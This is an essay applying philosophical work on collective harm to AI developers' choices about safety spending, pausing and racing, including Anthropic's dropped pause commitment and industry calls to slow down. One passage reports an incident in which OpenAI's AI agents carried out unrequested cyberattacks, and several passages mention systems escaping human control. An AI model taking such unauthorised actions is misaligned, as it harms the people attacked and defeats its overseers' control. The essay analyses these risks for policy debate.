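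Venkatesh doubts that the replacement is ever complete, since many emissions need no permit and some fossil fuel may stay in the ground. But even partial replacement weakens the reason to cut back. The philosopher John Broome estimated that a drive in an SUV does about a dollar's worth of expected harm. If other people burned 60% of the fuel a driver saved, leaving the car at home would avert only 40 cents' worth. Similarly, a developer that cancels an order for AI chips may achieve little if the manufacturer sells them to a rival. Buying the chips and leaving them idle would be like retiring a permit, but a very expensive way to slow an industry.

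Venkatesh's clothing example, taken from the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, shows that pre-emption can hold at every level of an industry. Small manufacturers sell to exporters, which sell to multinationals, and each firm believes it is close to the margin. A multinational that paid its suppliers enough to afford better conditions would lose business to a harsher competitor, just as a kinder manufacturer would. The firms could end the harm only by all acting together.

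Venkatesh suspects that consequentialists will have to turn, as Young does, to a political and collective solution. A law that bound every clothing firm, or every AI developer, would remove the advantage of undercutting a careful competitor. A firm therefore has some reason to support such a law if its support might make a difference. But this doesn't settle what the firm should do while there is no such law.

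### Two factories

Kagan thought people rarely know for certain that they can't make a difference, so the problem hardly arises. Pinkert (2015), in *What If I Cannot Make a Difference (and Know It)*, replies that such knowledge is common in markets where the amount sold barely depends on the price. His example is a rich warlord who buys weapons for child soldiers. The number he buys depends on his strategy and how many child soldiers he has, so each arms dealer knows that another will make the sale if she refuses.

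To isolate the problem, Pinkert imagines Ann and Ben, who own factories on opposite banks of a river. Each employs 100 people, and another 100 people make their living fishing downstream. Waste from either factory would kill all the fish. A factory that produces cleanly while the other pollutes can't compete and closes. The table shows how many people keep their livelihoods.

| | Ben produces cleanly | Ben pollutes |
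|---|---|---|
| Ann produces cleanly | 300 | 100 |
| Ann pollutes | 100 | 200 |

Pinkert adds that each owner would pollute even if the other produced cleanly, and that each knows this about the other. Both owners pollute. If Ann had produced cleanly, Ben would still have polluted, and she would only have put her own workers out of a job. The same is true of Ben. By the ordinary consequentialist test both acted rightly, yet together they ruined 100 people whom they could easily have spared. Pinkert accepts a form of moral harmony, so he thinks there must be something morally objectionable about at least one of them.

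He doesn't think the owners' fault can be that they pollute. A theory that told each owner to do what would be best if everyone did it would tell Ann to close her factory even though closing it would achieve nothing. Budolfson makes the same point in *The Inefficacy Objection to Deontology* with the example of a stampede. It would be best if everyone stopped running, but a person who stops alone gets trampled and saves nobody.

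Pinkert finds the fault in what each owner would have done if the other had acted differently. He proposes two requirements for agents. They must do what is best given how others actually behave, and they must also be disposed to do what is best however others might behave. Ann meets the first requirement but not the second, because she would have polluted even if Ben had produced cleanly. If both owners met both requirements, each would respond to clean production with clean production, so each would have reason to produce cleanly and the fish would live. Pinkert proves that the same holds for any number of agents, as long as they know what the others are doing and would still know it if the others acted differently.

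He defends the second requirement as a matter of virtue. Somebody who cared enough about the workers and the fishermen would respond to a chance to save them all, so Ann's stubbornness shows that she doesn't. This view applies sensibly to a developer whose rivals have all refused to invest. The developer does nothing wrong by keeping its money, but it has a serious moral fault if it would also have kept its money when two rivals had invested and the world's safety depended on a third investment. A developer that would have invested then doesn't have this fault, even if it never spends anything.

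In the dominant-rival case, the small developer has to do even less to meet the requirement. Its unit of safety spending is wasted whatever the rival does, so there is no situation it needs to be ready for.

The proposal has trouble when people choose at the same time. If Ann can't see Ben's choice, she can't be someone who would match it, so she has to act on her prediction. With these numbers, polluting is at least as good as producing cleanly if she thinks the chance that Ben will produce cleanly is at most one-third. If both owners expect this of each other, both will pollute, and perhaps neither is at fault under Pinkert's theory. The developers in the three-of-five case are in this position. Pinkert answers that people can often talk first, and that if Ann and Ben met both requirements, they would agree to produce cleanly. Where they can't talk, he suggests looking for an earlier failing,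 such as Ann's neglecting to find out about Ben. If there was no such failing, the outcome may result from an innocent mistake.

In *The Difference We Make*, Forcehimes and Semrau (2015) object that the two requirements can conflict. In their most extreme example, a man will kill twenty children unless you kill one of them. Killing one would save the other nineteen, but it may harden you so much that you would act badly in many other situations. They find the same conflict in ordinary life, because preparing one's character for remote possibilities takes time that could be spent doing good now. A developer would face this conflict if it kept a team of safety researchers in reserve for a joint effort that its rivals were never going to start.

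Forcehimes and Semrau also ask how Ann and Ben became so stubborn. If Ann's stubbornness came from a bad earlier choice, ordinary consequentialists can already condemn that choice. If her choice was harmless only because Ben was already stubborn, Ben's can't be excused the same way, because he became stubborn first. They conclude that the case either contains a wrong act or makes no sense. But this objection seems weaker if both owners became stubborn at the same moment, since each choice would then make no difference given the other, just as with the polluting itself.

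Pinkert adds that agents should also let others know they are willing to cooperate, though he admits he hasn't justified this requirement. An arms dealer could sign a contract not to supply the warlord if enough other dealers signed too. Or she could simply stop supplying him, to show the others she is willing to cooperate. A developer could make a similar conditional pledge, which would require little of it unless its rivals joined. But once those rivals have made choices they can't reverse, a pledge can only affect what they do next time.

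### Doing one's part

Other philosophers look for a reason in a person's relation to a group. Nefsky's *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm* (2015) discusses Christopher Kutz's account, on which people take part in a collective action if they act intending to do their part in it. Each participant can then say "we did it" and is answerable for the result, even if it would have been the same without them.

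Kutz illustrates this with two friends at a picnic. While one fetches the drinks, the other ruins a flower bed by spreading the blanket over it. The first friend may owe the gardener an apology, because it was her picnic too. Nefsky accepts this for the sake of argument but points out that she did nothing she shouldn't have done. Someone can therefore be answerable for a harm without having had a reason to act differently. Kutz also recognises that many harms involve no shared project. Drivers don't intend to warm the planet together, and competing AI developers don't intend to cause a catastrophe together, though the developers could share a project of preventing one.

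Nefsky's main objection concerns that second kind of project. Suppose one of the altruists in Drops of Water asks why she should pour in her pint if it's useless. Saying that she would be doing her part to relieve the men doesn't answer her question, because a useless act isn't part of relieving them. That answer works only if the pint does some good. Nefsky calls this the superfluity problem.

Kutz sometimes allows that people can also do their part by expressing support for a group. Contributing a useless pint of water would then count, but so would wearing a T-shirt that says "I support the rehydration project!" The altruist could wear the T-shirt and drink the water herself. Nefsky later named this the disconnect problem. It is a failure of what Asker calls connectedness, because no number of T-shirts would relieve anyone's thirst.

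She finds the same dilemma in appeals to fairness. On a view developed by the philosopher Garrett Cullity, the altruists together have an obligation to relieve the men, and it's unfair for some to leave the work to others. Glover had rejected this kind of argument. If eight people need to get a car up a hill and six could manage it, the two who sit down make the others push harder, but someone who stays at home on election day doesn't add to the other voters' work.

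Nefsky thinks Glover missed the point about fairness, which concerns doing one's share rather than making others worse off. In her example, people are pushing a car, and one of them, Small, has the strength of a two-year-old. However hard he pushes, the car goes no faster and the others' work gets no easier. If fairness requires something of Small, it must be a useful task, because useless pushing doesn't count as a share of the work. An altruist who is bothered by having water when the others have given theirs away could make things equal by pouring her pint on the ground.

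Cullity also concedes that it isn't unfair to hold back until others have started, so fairness gives a developer no reason to invest in safety when all its rivals have skimped. Fairness is more relevant when three rivals have already paid and the world is safe. A fourth developer that skimps then enjoys the same safety for free and, unlike Glover's voter, may leave the others worse off, because it can spend the money on overtaking them. That does look unfair, but the remedy would be to share the three rivals' costs, because a fourth investment in safety isn't needed.

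Theories that don't judge acts by their results also have trouble explaining why someone should add a pint of water to the cart. A generous person wouldn't make a donation that did nothing, so we can appeal to generosity only if we assume that the pint is useful. Under Kant's test, you may act on a principle only if you could will that everyone act on it. Nefsky observes that an altruist could will that nobody add water to the cart, since she isn't thirsty herself. The altruist couldn't will that nobody ever help people in need, but keeping the pint is a refusal to help only if pouring it would help.

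Nefsky thinks fairness and participation can still add to a reason once something else has shown that the act isn't useless. For example, while the other four developers are still undecided, each could help to avert catastrophe and may also owe it to the others to do so. She objects to relying on such considerations alone, as a developer would have to once the outcome was settled.

### A quarter, a canal and a single drop

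Wieland and van Oeveren (2020), in *Participation and Superfluity*, try to escape the dilemma with a less demanding idea of participation, which requires no particular intention. People take part in a group's effect if they add to the quantity that produces it, such as the water in the cart or the greenhouse gas in the air, and enough others add to it too. They have a reason to add if the group does good, and to refrain if it does harm. This account doesn't have to assume that a pint is useful, because even a useless pint adds to the water in the cart.

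Nefsky designed Vending Machine as a test of this account. The quarter can't buy the hikers another granola bar, but it adds to the money in the machine. The passer-by who put it in would take part in feeding them, so the account gives her a reason to do it. Nefsky thinks this is no reason at all. She compares the passer-by to a fourth person with no money who asks to hold the granola bars for a moment before the hikers get them. He would be inserting himself into the process just as uselessly.

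A defender could say that the relevant quantity is food, not money, so the quarter adds nothing. But by the same reasoning, emissions would count only if they changed the temperature, and the account would no longer explain why one more drive matters. Nefsky also changes the example so that two people each give a cup of rice and the third gives a hundredth of a grain. The third person adds to the food without making the hikers any less hungry.

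Her other test, Locks, involves harm. Dr. Evil and his henchman are raising the water in a canal to drown the spy Austin Powers, who can't swim. You jump in to rescue him, and your body raises the water by an amount far too small to matter. The account implies that you are taking part in the drowning, because you have helped raise the water that may drown him. Wieland and van Oeveren could reply that the chance of saving him easily outweighs your reason to stay out, but Nefsky thinks you had no such reason.

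The small developer in the dominant-rival case is like the passer-by with the quarter. By Wieland and van Oeveren's test, it would take part in averting the catastrophe if the rival invested. But if giving the quarter is pointless, so is spending the unit. The same is true for the fifth developer in an industry where three others have already paid, even though its contribution is as large as theirs.

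Suppose there is some reason to participate in this thin sense. Nefsky objects that giving a drop of water would then satisfy that reason as well as giving a pint, and even a molecule would be enough. If the whole pint is useless, it's hard to see why giving more water would count as participating more. Someone who takes up two seats at a concert doesn't take part in it twice as much. Similarly, a developer could participate in making AI safe by paying for an hour of testing, but if every developer did only that, the catastrophe would happen.

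The 2020 account also counted groups that could have existed but never will, so Nefsky objected that it would give her a reason to avoid her own quiet street. Wieland (2022) revised the account in *Participation and Degrees*. His main example is a party during the coronavirus pandemic, where the reason not to join gets stronger as more people join and as the virus becomes more likely to spread among them. *Participation and Degrees* distinguishes groups that actually cause harm, groups that may still grow large enough to cause it, and groups that never will. A few guests in a large room with no risk of infection are a group of the third kind, and Nefsky reports that Wieland no longer thinks such groups give a reason to stay away.

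Wieland explains these degrees by the attitudes people express when they join. Going to a party that is likely to make many people ill shows more disregard for them than going to one that probably won't. That seems right about parties, but Nefsky replies that participation doesn't explain it. The rescuer in Locks adds to the water without expressing disregard for Powers, and the passer-by who knows her quarter is useless can keep it without being callous. So something more than adding to a total must make some acts callous.

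She also points out that on the revised view, the reason is strongest when the outcome is certain. A developer would have the strongest reason to join a safety effort when its rivals had already guaranteed success, even though its money would then be wasted. This is backwards if the aim is to prevent avoidable harm. The view makes more sense as an account of which harms a person should be willing to be part of.

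### Two problems that look alike

Nefsky supports her claim that many writers have confused these two questions by comparing open cases, where the outcome still depends on what people do, with closed ones. In Certain Water, a closed case, a machine will fill the cart anyway. People can take part, show solidarity and express concern there, or in her imaginary doomed climate, just as well as in the open versions. So reasons like these can't explain why it matters whether the outcome is still open.

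The problem of collective impact concerns harm that people can still avoid. A separate problem is why anyone should refuse to be a cause of harm, or to be associated with its cause, when the harm will happen anyway. George faces this separate problem, and he would face it even if no group were involved.

Nefsky's clearest example of the second problem has only two people who might do the harm. The first is certain to shoot a victim, and that shot will be enough to kill. The second could fire at the same moment without making the death more painful. Most people would say the second person has a strong reason not to fire. This is puzzling only because the death is inevitable. If the first shot weren't certain, the second might be the one that killed, which would explain the reason not to fire.

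The two kinds of reason also seem to behave differently once the outcome is fixed. In Certain Water, it is hard to see what an altruist does wrong by drinking her pint, since the men will have all they need, but the second person with a gun has no such excuse. So people who feel that George shouldn't take the job may well be right, but that feeling is poor evidence that an altruist should pour a pint into a cart that a machine is about to fill. Neither the expected-value answer nor Nefsky's account of helping explains George's reason, but that doesn't count against them, since they address the other problem.

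### Being part of a harm that will happen anyway

Accounts of complicity try to explain why someone like the second gunman should hold back. Katz (2023), in *Consumer Complicity and the Problem of Individual Causal Efficacy*, starts from Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin's definition, on which people are complicit if they knowingly contribute causally to someone else's wrongdoing. Katz argues that a person can do this without changing the outcome. If ten thousand strangers each throw a rock at a man, all the rocks hit him at once, and ten would have been enough to kill him, each stranger helped cause his death.

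Katz's main example is Carla, who buys a dress from a large chain whose suppliers use child slaves. Suppose the chain would stop stocking the dresses if fewer than ten thousand customers bought them, but a million do. Carla's purchase doesn't affect what the chain does, but Katz argues that she is complicit because her purchase is still part of what keeps the trade going.

Katz admits that this may not matter much. Lepora and Goodin measure how wrong an act of complicity is by multiplying the badness of the main wrong by the size of the contribution. Slavery is terrible, but Carla's share in it is minute. If a fairly made dress cost the same, she should obviously buy that one. But if it cost three times as much and she had little money for her family, Katz thinks buying the cheaper dress might be permissible.

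Katz therefore looks for reasons that don't depend on the size of the contribution. By buying the dress, Carla may betray her own values, become more indifferent to wrongdoing, or show disrespect for the slaves. But he doesn't think this disrespect is a clear moral wrong. He compares avoiding it to doing more for others than duty requires, and says people can reasonably expect one another to avoid it.

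Budolfson argues that if any link to wrongdoing gave people a strong reason not to buy something, they would have a strong reason to avoid nearly everything in the shops, since almost all of it has travelled by lorry and oil companies routinely violate people's rights. He suggests that the strength of the reason depends on how essential the harm is to the act. Criminals control much of the trade in some avocados, but avocados could easily reach the shops without them. He contrasts this with an imaginary skin cream that manufacturers can make only by killing people, where each death supplies 100,000 bottles. Using the cream would be much worse than eating the avocados, even if one more customer made no difference to either trade and the harm per purchase were the same.

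Both ideas make the reason stronger for an AI developer than for a shopper. One of five companies that each release a reckless system contributes far more than one of a million customers. George would be doing the research himself, not making a small contribution to somebody else's, and his share is no smaller if another scientist would have replaced him. Under Budolfson's test, buying chips from a manufacturer that supplies a reckless rival is like buying the avocados, since the chips don't depend on the rival's recklessness. Selling a system that nobody yet knows how to make safe is closer to selling the cream.

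### Paying for safety and building the danger

A developer often has reason both to spend on safety and to avoid building a dangerous system, but when catastrophe is certain, one reason can hold without the other. Suppose a rival will release a system on Friday that is sure to cause a catastrophe, and nobody can stop it. A second developer could fund research towards a shared defence, but the defence can't be ready in time. It could also release an equally dangerous system of its own on the same day.

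Once rivals have settled the outcome, the developer can no longer justify paying for the defence on the grounds that it might avert the catastrophe. The developer is like an altruist who brings water for the cart after it has left for the desert. It can still have a reason not to release its own system, because that reason never depended on averting anything. Releasing the system would make the developer one of the causes of the catastrophe, like the second of two people who shoot the same victim. The claim that someone else will build it anyway is relevant only to whether the catastrophe happens.

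This remaining reason can support one kind of safety spending. A developer that is going to release a system anyway can spend money to keep that system from being among those that cause the catastrophe. But the purpose would be to avoid doing harm rather than to prevent the catastrophe, and the developer could avoid doing harm without spending anything by not releasing a system. The reason doesn't support spending on a shared defence that can't work.

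It also applies less clearly in the three-of-five case. A developer that keeps its money while a common defence fails has not prevented the catastrophe, which is different from causing it as a gunman causes a death. If skimping means releasing a system without proper safeguards, the developer is much more like the gunman. If it only means declining to fund research, the developer may have no reason left to fund it once three rivals have skimped for good.

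It is harder to say how strong the remaining reason is. Williams's example is difficult partly because George may need the salary and the scientist who replaces him may do worse things with the job. A developer could likewise argue that its own system would do less damage than the one customers would use instead, but that argument fails if the rival's system will cause the same catastrophe on the same day. If the catastrophe is certain and close, the developer also has less to gain by going ahead, because it will not survive long enough to benefit much from the profits. Even a weak reason not to take part might then be enough.

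If safety were certain instead, both reasons would disappear. With a perfect defence already in place, another safety programme would add nothing, and a careless system couldn't cause the catastrophe, although it might still do smaller harms. The remaining reason would be fairness to the companies that had paid for the defence.

Even if a catastrophe is certain, its timing and extent may still depend on the developer. If a safety programme could delay the disaster by a month or protect one city from it, the developer would have an ordinary reason to pay for those benefits.

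## Do AI companies' arguments about acting alone hold up?

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, once promised to stop building more capable AI if it couldn't put strong enough protections in place. In February 2026 it dropped that promise, arguing that pausing alone could leave the world less safe. This is a stronger claim than that one company's restraint makes no difference. Since then its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for the whole industry to slow down, while critics have accused Anthropic of racing towards the danger it warns about.

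### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy required stronger protections at each level of AI capability, and the company committed to pause if it couldn't put them in place before reaching the next level, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research group GovAI.

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem. Anthropic had promised to make its own models acceptably safe whatever other developers did, but the risk to society depends on all of them. If one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, Anthropic argues, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that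 this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons when it announced the change. It had hoped that clear evidence of dangerous abilities would persuade governments and competitors to act, but the evidence was ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but it couldn't show from those tests that the risk was high either. The US government had also moved slowly on safety. And one company might be unable to provide some of the protections planned for later models, such as security against the world's most capable state hackers.

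That last difficulty justifies dropping a promise to pause only if pausing alone would be useless or harmful, because the promise was for exactly the situation in which protections weren't ready. The case for dropping it therefore depends mostly on the argument about competitors.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz treats Anthropic's policy change as a matter of trust, because the company abandoned a commitment not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous. He also reports that Holden Karnofsky, who advocated for the new policy, thinks the earlier strategy of making specific commitments was a mistake.

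Anthropic's policy change mainly affects when it would stop development. It still plans to keep or improve its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons regardless of what other companies do. Other plans, such as research into much stronger security, are public goals rather than firm commitments, and it will report progress on them.

### What still depends on competitors

Anthropic still listed the July 2026 version of its policy as current on 2 December. Three commitments in an appendix depend on competitors.

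| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor soon will | To delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, delaying if necessary |
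| A competitor has a much better protection that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The threshold for a "highly capable" model is high. Anthropic's models must either be able to replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or have helped to roughly double the rate of AI progress.

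Neither of Anthropic's promises to delay covers a close race against a careless rival, because Anthropic would have no significant lead to give up and couldn't say that all its competitors had contained the risk. It says it would still "strongly consider" pausing, and it clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate. But rivals can't rely on these statements as they could on a commitment to pause.

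In April 2025, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, updated its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. If another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI said, "we may adjust our requirements". It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and assess that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause.

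OpenAI's rule requires more than Anthropic's when nobody knows what rivals are doing. OpenAI keeps its safeguards in place unless it confirms that a rival has been careless, while Anthropic's promise to match its competitors applies only if it has strong evidence that all of them have been careful.

Whether a company can meet OpenAI's condition about overall risk also depends on how the risk arises. In Polborn's model, the loosest restrictions determine the risk, so a company could loosen its own to match a careless rival's without increasing it. In Gan's scenario, each lab adds to the risk, so a company that loosened its restrictions would always increase it.

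The heads of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no single company can slow down without help from regulators, according to Semafor.

### Calls to slow down together

In June 2026 Anthropic became the first leading developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The next month, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they wanted the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if this ever became necessary, but weren't asking for an immediate pause. OpenAI endorsed the idea, saying in a statement that the world might at some point need to pace AI's advance (quoted in Mowshowitz,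 *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*).

Amodei went further in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that developers must slow down so that safety work could keep up. He was also alarmed by an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. He proposed three steps:

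- Each company gives outside evaluators access like an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with government support because some kinds of agreement raise legal problems.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to taking the first step alone. In November it also committed to waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, and to delaying the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also proposed laws for all frontier developers, including a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days. But he still rejected a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI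 first.

Many people saw a conflict between these warnings and Anthropic's business. On 18 November, the day before the company first sold shares to the public, the Center for AI Safety announced a joint statement against it in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026). *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first. It also says the company uses its reputation for safety to attract investors and employees, has quietly weakened its safety pledges, and has lobbied for regulation that serves its own interests. The statement had more than 1,000 signatories within a week, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety.

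A company may be guilty of all this and still be right that pausing alone would do no good. The companies make three arguments, which depend on different facts.

### "Our restraint would change nothing"

The simplest argument for carrying on is this:

1. If our rivals keep racing, catastrophe is as likely whatever we do.
2. Our rivals will keep racing, whatever we do.
3. We have reason to accept the cost of slowing down only if this might make catastrophe less likely.
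4. So we have no reason to slow down.

The argument depends mostly on the second premise, that rivals are certain to race. This is easy to confuse with the weaker claim that rivals won't respond to what the company does. A company may have good evidence for the weaker claim, but that isn't evidence for the premise. Suppose safety requires restraint from all five developers, and each rival independently has a 40% chance of holding back for its own reasons. The chance that all four hold back is about 2.6%, so the fifth developer's restraint lowers the risk of catastrophe by about 2.6 percentage points, even though it influences nobody. With the earlier figures of 10,000 for the loss and 100 for the cost, restraint is worthwhile if each rival's chance of holding back is above about 32%.

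Anthropic's account also counts against the idea that rivals never respond. It says its first policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar ones within months, and that some companies have since introduced similar protections against biological weapons. Amodei says that when recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down, and that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few recruits have done so.

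This evidence comes from a company with an interest in its own influence, and it concerns practices that were fairly cheap to copy. Anthropic says it introduced its current protections at a reasonable cost. A company that paused for a long time could fall behind, so rivals that copied the protections might not copy a pause.

In her December 2022 essay *Let's think about slowing down AI*, AI researcher Katja Grace questioned the assumption that AI development is unstoppable. She pointed out that people have held back other valuable technologies, including human cloning. She also doubted that AI is an ordinary arms race, since winning is worth little if the system would probably kill the winner too. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm facing a great enough danger slows down even if its rival doesn't.

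Even if rivals race, the first premise may be false for the leading company. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) observed in September that Anthropic was winning the AI race. If the danger depends on the most capable system, a leader that slows down delays the danger until a rival catches up.

The delay may be short, however. Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, estimates that one of Anthropic's measures, a 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress, would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks. He estimates that delaying one training run by six weeks would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but two weeks is less than 4% of a year.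 These measures would therefore change almost nothing, though a stronger measure might have a larger effect.

The expected-value account accepts the third premise, so it supports the argument only if the first two premises are true or the company's influence is too small to justify the cost. Nefsky would reject the third premise while safety is still possible. Gunnemyr and Touborg would reject it even after safety is no longer possible, at least in an industry where the companies are equals. On the participation account, a company has a reason not to release one of the systems that cause the catastrophe, even if the company can't prevent the catastrophe.

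### Safeguards and pauses change different things

The argument that acting alone makes no difference may hold for a pause but not for safety spending. A small company far behind the leaders might achieve nothing by stopping, but its rivals could still use any safety methods it published. Amodei relies partly on this when he argues that Anthropic's existence reduces the risk from everyone's models.

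The claim that acting alone doesn't help may also be true of safety spending but not of a pause. Suppose a terrorist wants help with a biological weapon and two companies offer equally capable models. If only one company has strong safeguards, they won't stop the terrorist, who can use the other company's model. They may stop the attack if the careful company's model is the only one capable enough to help. A leading company that delayed a more capable model would prevent anyone from using or stealing it during the delay, whatever safeguards its rivals had.

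A company's safeguards against losing control of its own system are harder for rivals to undercut. If the company secures a system that would have escaped, that system will not escape from a rival instead. Another company's system might still escape, but if each system can cause a separate disaster, controlling one reduces the total risk.

A company can't defend a small safety budget by showing that a pause would be futile, or defend building more powerful models by pointing to its useful safety research. It has to justify each decision separately, by comparing what would happen with and without that decision.

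### "A less careful rival would take our place"

Anthropic's main argument makes a stronger claim about what would happen if it stopped:

1. If we paused or left, our rivals would build equally powerful systems about as soon.
2. They would take less care than we do.
3. We would lose much of our ability to do safety research and influence the industry.
4. So the world would be less safe without us in the race, and we should stay in it.

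A company can't consistently claim both that the world would be worse without it and that its choices change nothing. If Anthropic's presence makes a difference, so does the way it behaves. The first claim might justify staying in the race, but it doesn't justify skimping on safety, because the company's whole case for staying is that it takes more care than its replacement would.

The argument depends mostly on its first premise, which makes it a version of George the chemist's problem. If a rival took the developer's place a year later, or with a weaker system, stopping would still do some good. Anthropic seems to recognise this in its promise to delay when it has a significant lead, since no rival could take its place during that time.

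Leaving the field for good would be riskier than a short pause, since rivals could hire the departing company's researchers and buy the computing power it no longer used. A company that paused could keep its staff and put them to work on safety. Anthropic worries that a developer that fell behind would no longer be able to do that work. That seems plausible after several years, but a company that paused for a few months would not run out of things to study, since Amodei calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well.

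A company that stays in the race can also speed it up. Amodei admits that being ahead helps Anthropic push others to improve their practices but "also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic draws its rivals into a race towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, as well as a race towards better safety. He thinks even Anthropic's standards are woefully inadequate, so the safety gains don't justify the acceleration. He also points to Amodei's concession that a company can encourage better practices without being in front.

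Suppose, as an invented example, that the chance of catastrophe would be 30% if a careful company left the race. If it stayed, other developers would adopt its safety methods, which would cut the risk by a fifth, to 24%. But if its presence also made everyone go faster, and this raised the risk before counting those methods to 40%, the final risk would be 32%, and the company should leave. Staying reduces the risk only if the risk before counting those methods stays below 37.5%.

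Nobody has measured either effect for a real company, and each side tends to emphasise the one that supports its case. Amodei cites the practices that rivals copied, while *The MisAnthropic Statement* cites the race and the weakened pledges. The statement doesn't estimate what Anthropic's rivals would do if Anthropic stopped, so it doesn't refute the first premise. It does count against the second, because a company that relaxes its commitments under pressure may not stay more careful than its competitors.

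Amodei's concern that an authoritarian state such as China might build AI first would remain even if every American company paused. Lifland partly agrees. He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China. But he concludes that international agreement is probably necessary, which Amodei emphasizes much less.

If the premises are true, the expected-value account supports staying in the race. Nefsky's account may also give Anthropic a reason to stay, because its research could help avert catastrophe. But the other two accounts give reasons against releasing a second dangerous system, because doing so would make the catastrophe harder to prevent and make the company a participant in it. To justify such a release, Anthropic would need to show that the benefits of staying in the race outweigh these reasons, which is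 harder than showing that a rival would have released a dangerous system anyway.

### "We will act if others do"

A conditional commitment seems to avoid the cost of restraining oneself alone:

1. Restraint will prevent catastrophe only if enough of us hold back.
2. We can't yet count on enough of our rivals to do so.
3. If we promise to hold back when they do, we can all be safe without anyone being left to hold back alone.
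4. So we should promise to match our rivals' restraint, but not to go first.

This argument depends mainly on its third premise, which is true only if somebody can trigger the promises and each company can tell when the others have kept theirs.

Suppose every developer in the three-of-five case promises to invest in safety once the other four have. If nobody has invested yet, all five can keep their promises without ever investing. The promises would work better if each developer agreed to invest as soon as the other four had made the same promise, because all five would then have to invest once the last one had promised.

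Demanding restraint from every rival can also be too strict. If a developer needs two of its four rivals to join it to avert catastrophe, and each is independently 90% likely to be willing to invest, the chance that at least two are willing is 99.6%, while the chance that all four are is about 66%. A developer that insisted on all four would often hold back when its investment could have completed the defence. Anthropic's promise to match its competitors refers to *all* those with highly capable models. That makes sense if the least careful developer determines the danger, as in Polborn's model, but not if each developer's restraint reduces it.

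One developer can break the deadlock by going first. Suppose a second developer has promised to invest if one other does, and a third has promised to invest if two others do. If the first invests unconditionally, all three will invest. The first developer takes the risk that nobody will follow. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, a leading firm whose slowdown got no response lost very little, but a real company could lose far more if its lead were smaller or its pause longer. Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after it announced its waiting period and training delay, though investors may have judged these measures too small to matter.

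Easy steps that a company takes alone can make larger conditional promises possible. Outside evaluators don't slow a company down much, but they could tell its rivals whether it was keeping its promises. The tools that the employees requested could show whether companies were keeping to a wider agreement. Without these tools, a company can always say that its evidence about its rivals isn't strong enough for it to act on its promise.

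Rivals also have to believe that the promise will last. Anthropic's board can change the company's policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company. Anthropic has already dropped one promise because competitors might not follow, so it may find it harder to convince them that it will keep another. Karpf questions more broadly whether the AI industry should be allowed to regulate itself. If a law bound every company, none would have to wait for the rest. Amodei wants such a law, though his proposed waiting period is at least four times as long as the one he adopted voluntarily.

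Under the four accounts, promising to hold back if rivals do is different from actually holding back. The promise has expected value if it raises the chance that others will hold back, and it may help in Nefsky's sense if it could be part of what leads them to do so. A sincere promise can also bring safety closer, because fewer companies would then have to change their minds. But a company that releases a dangerous system while it waits is still taking part in any harm that follows, even if it would gladly have stopped with its rivals.

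Lifland proposes that the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, without waiting for others to do so. This would gain time and show China that the United States was serious about a slowdown, which it would then try very hard to negotiate. Development would resume only if negotiations failed and China's leaders seemed determined to race regardless, and then it would proceed as slowly as possible without losing to China. A company could make a similar offer by pausing for a fixed period and saying publicly what its rivals would have to do for the pause to continue.
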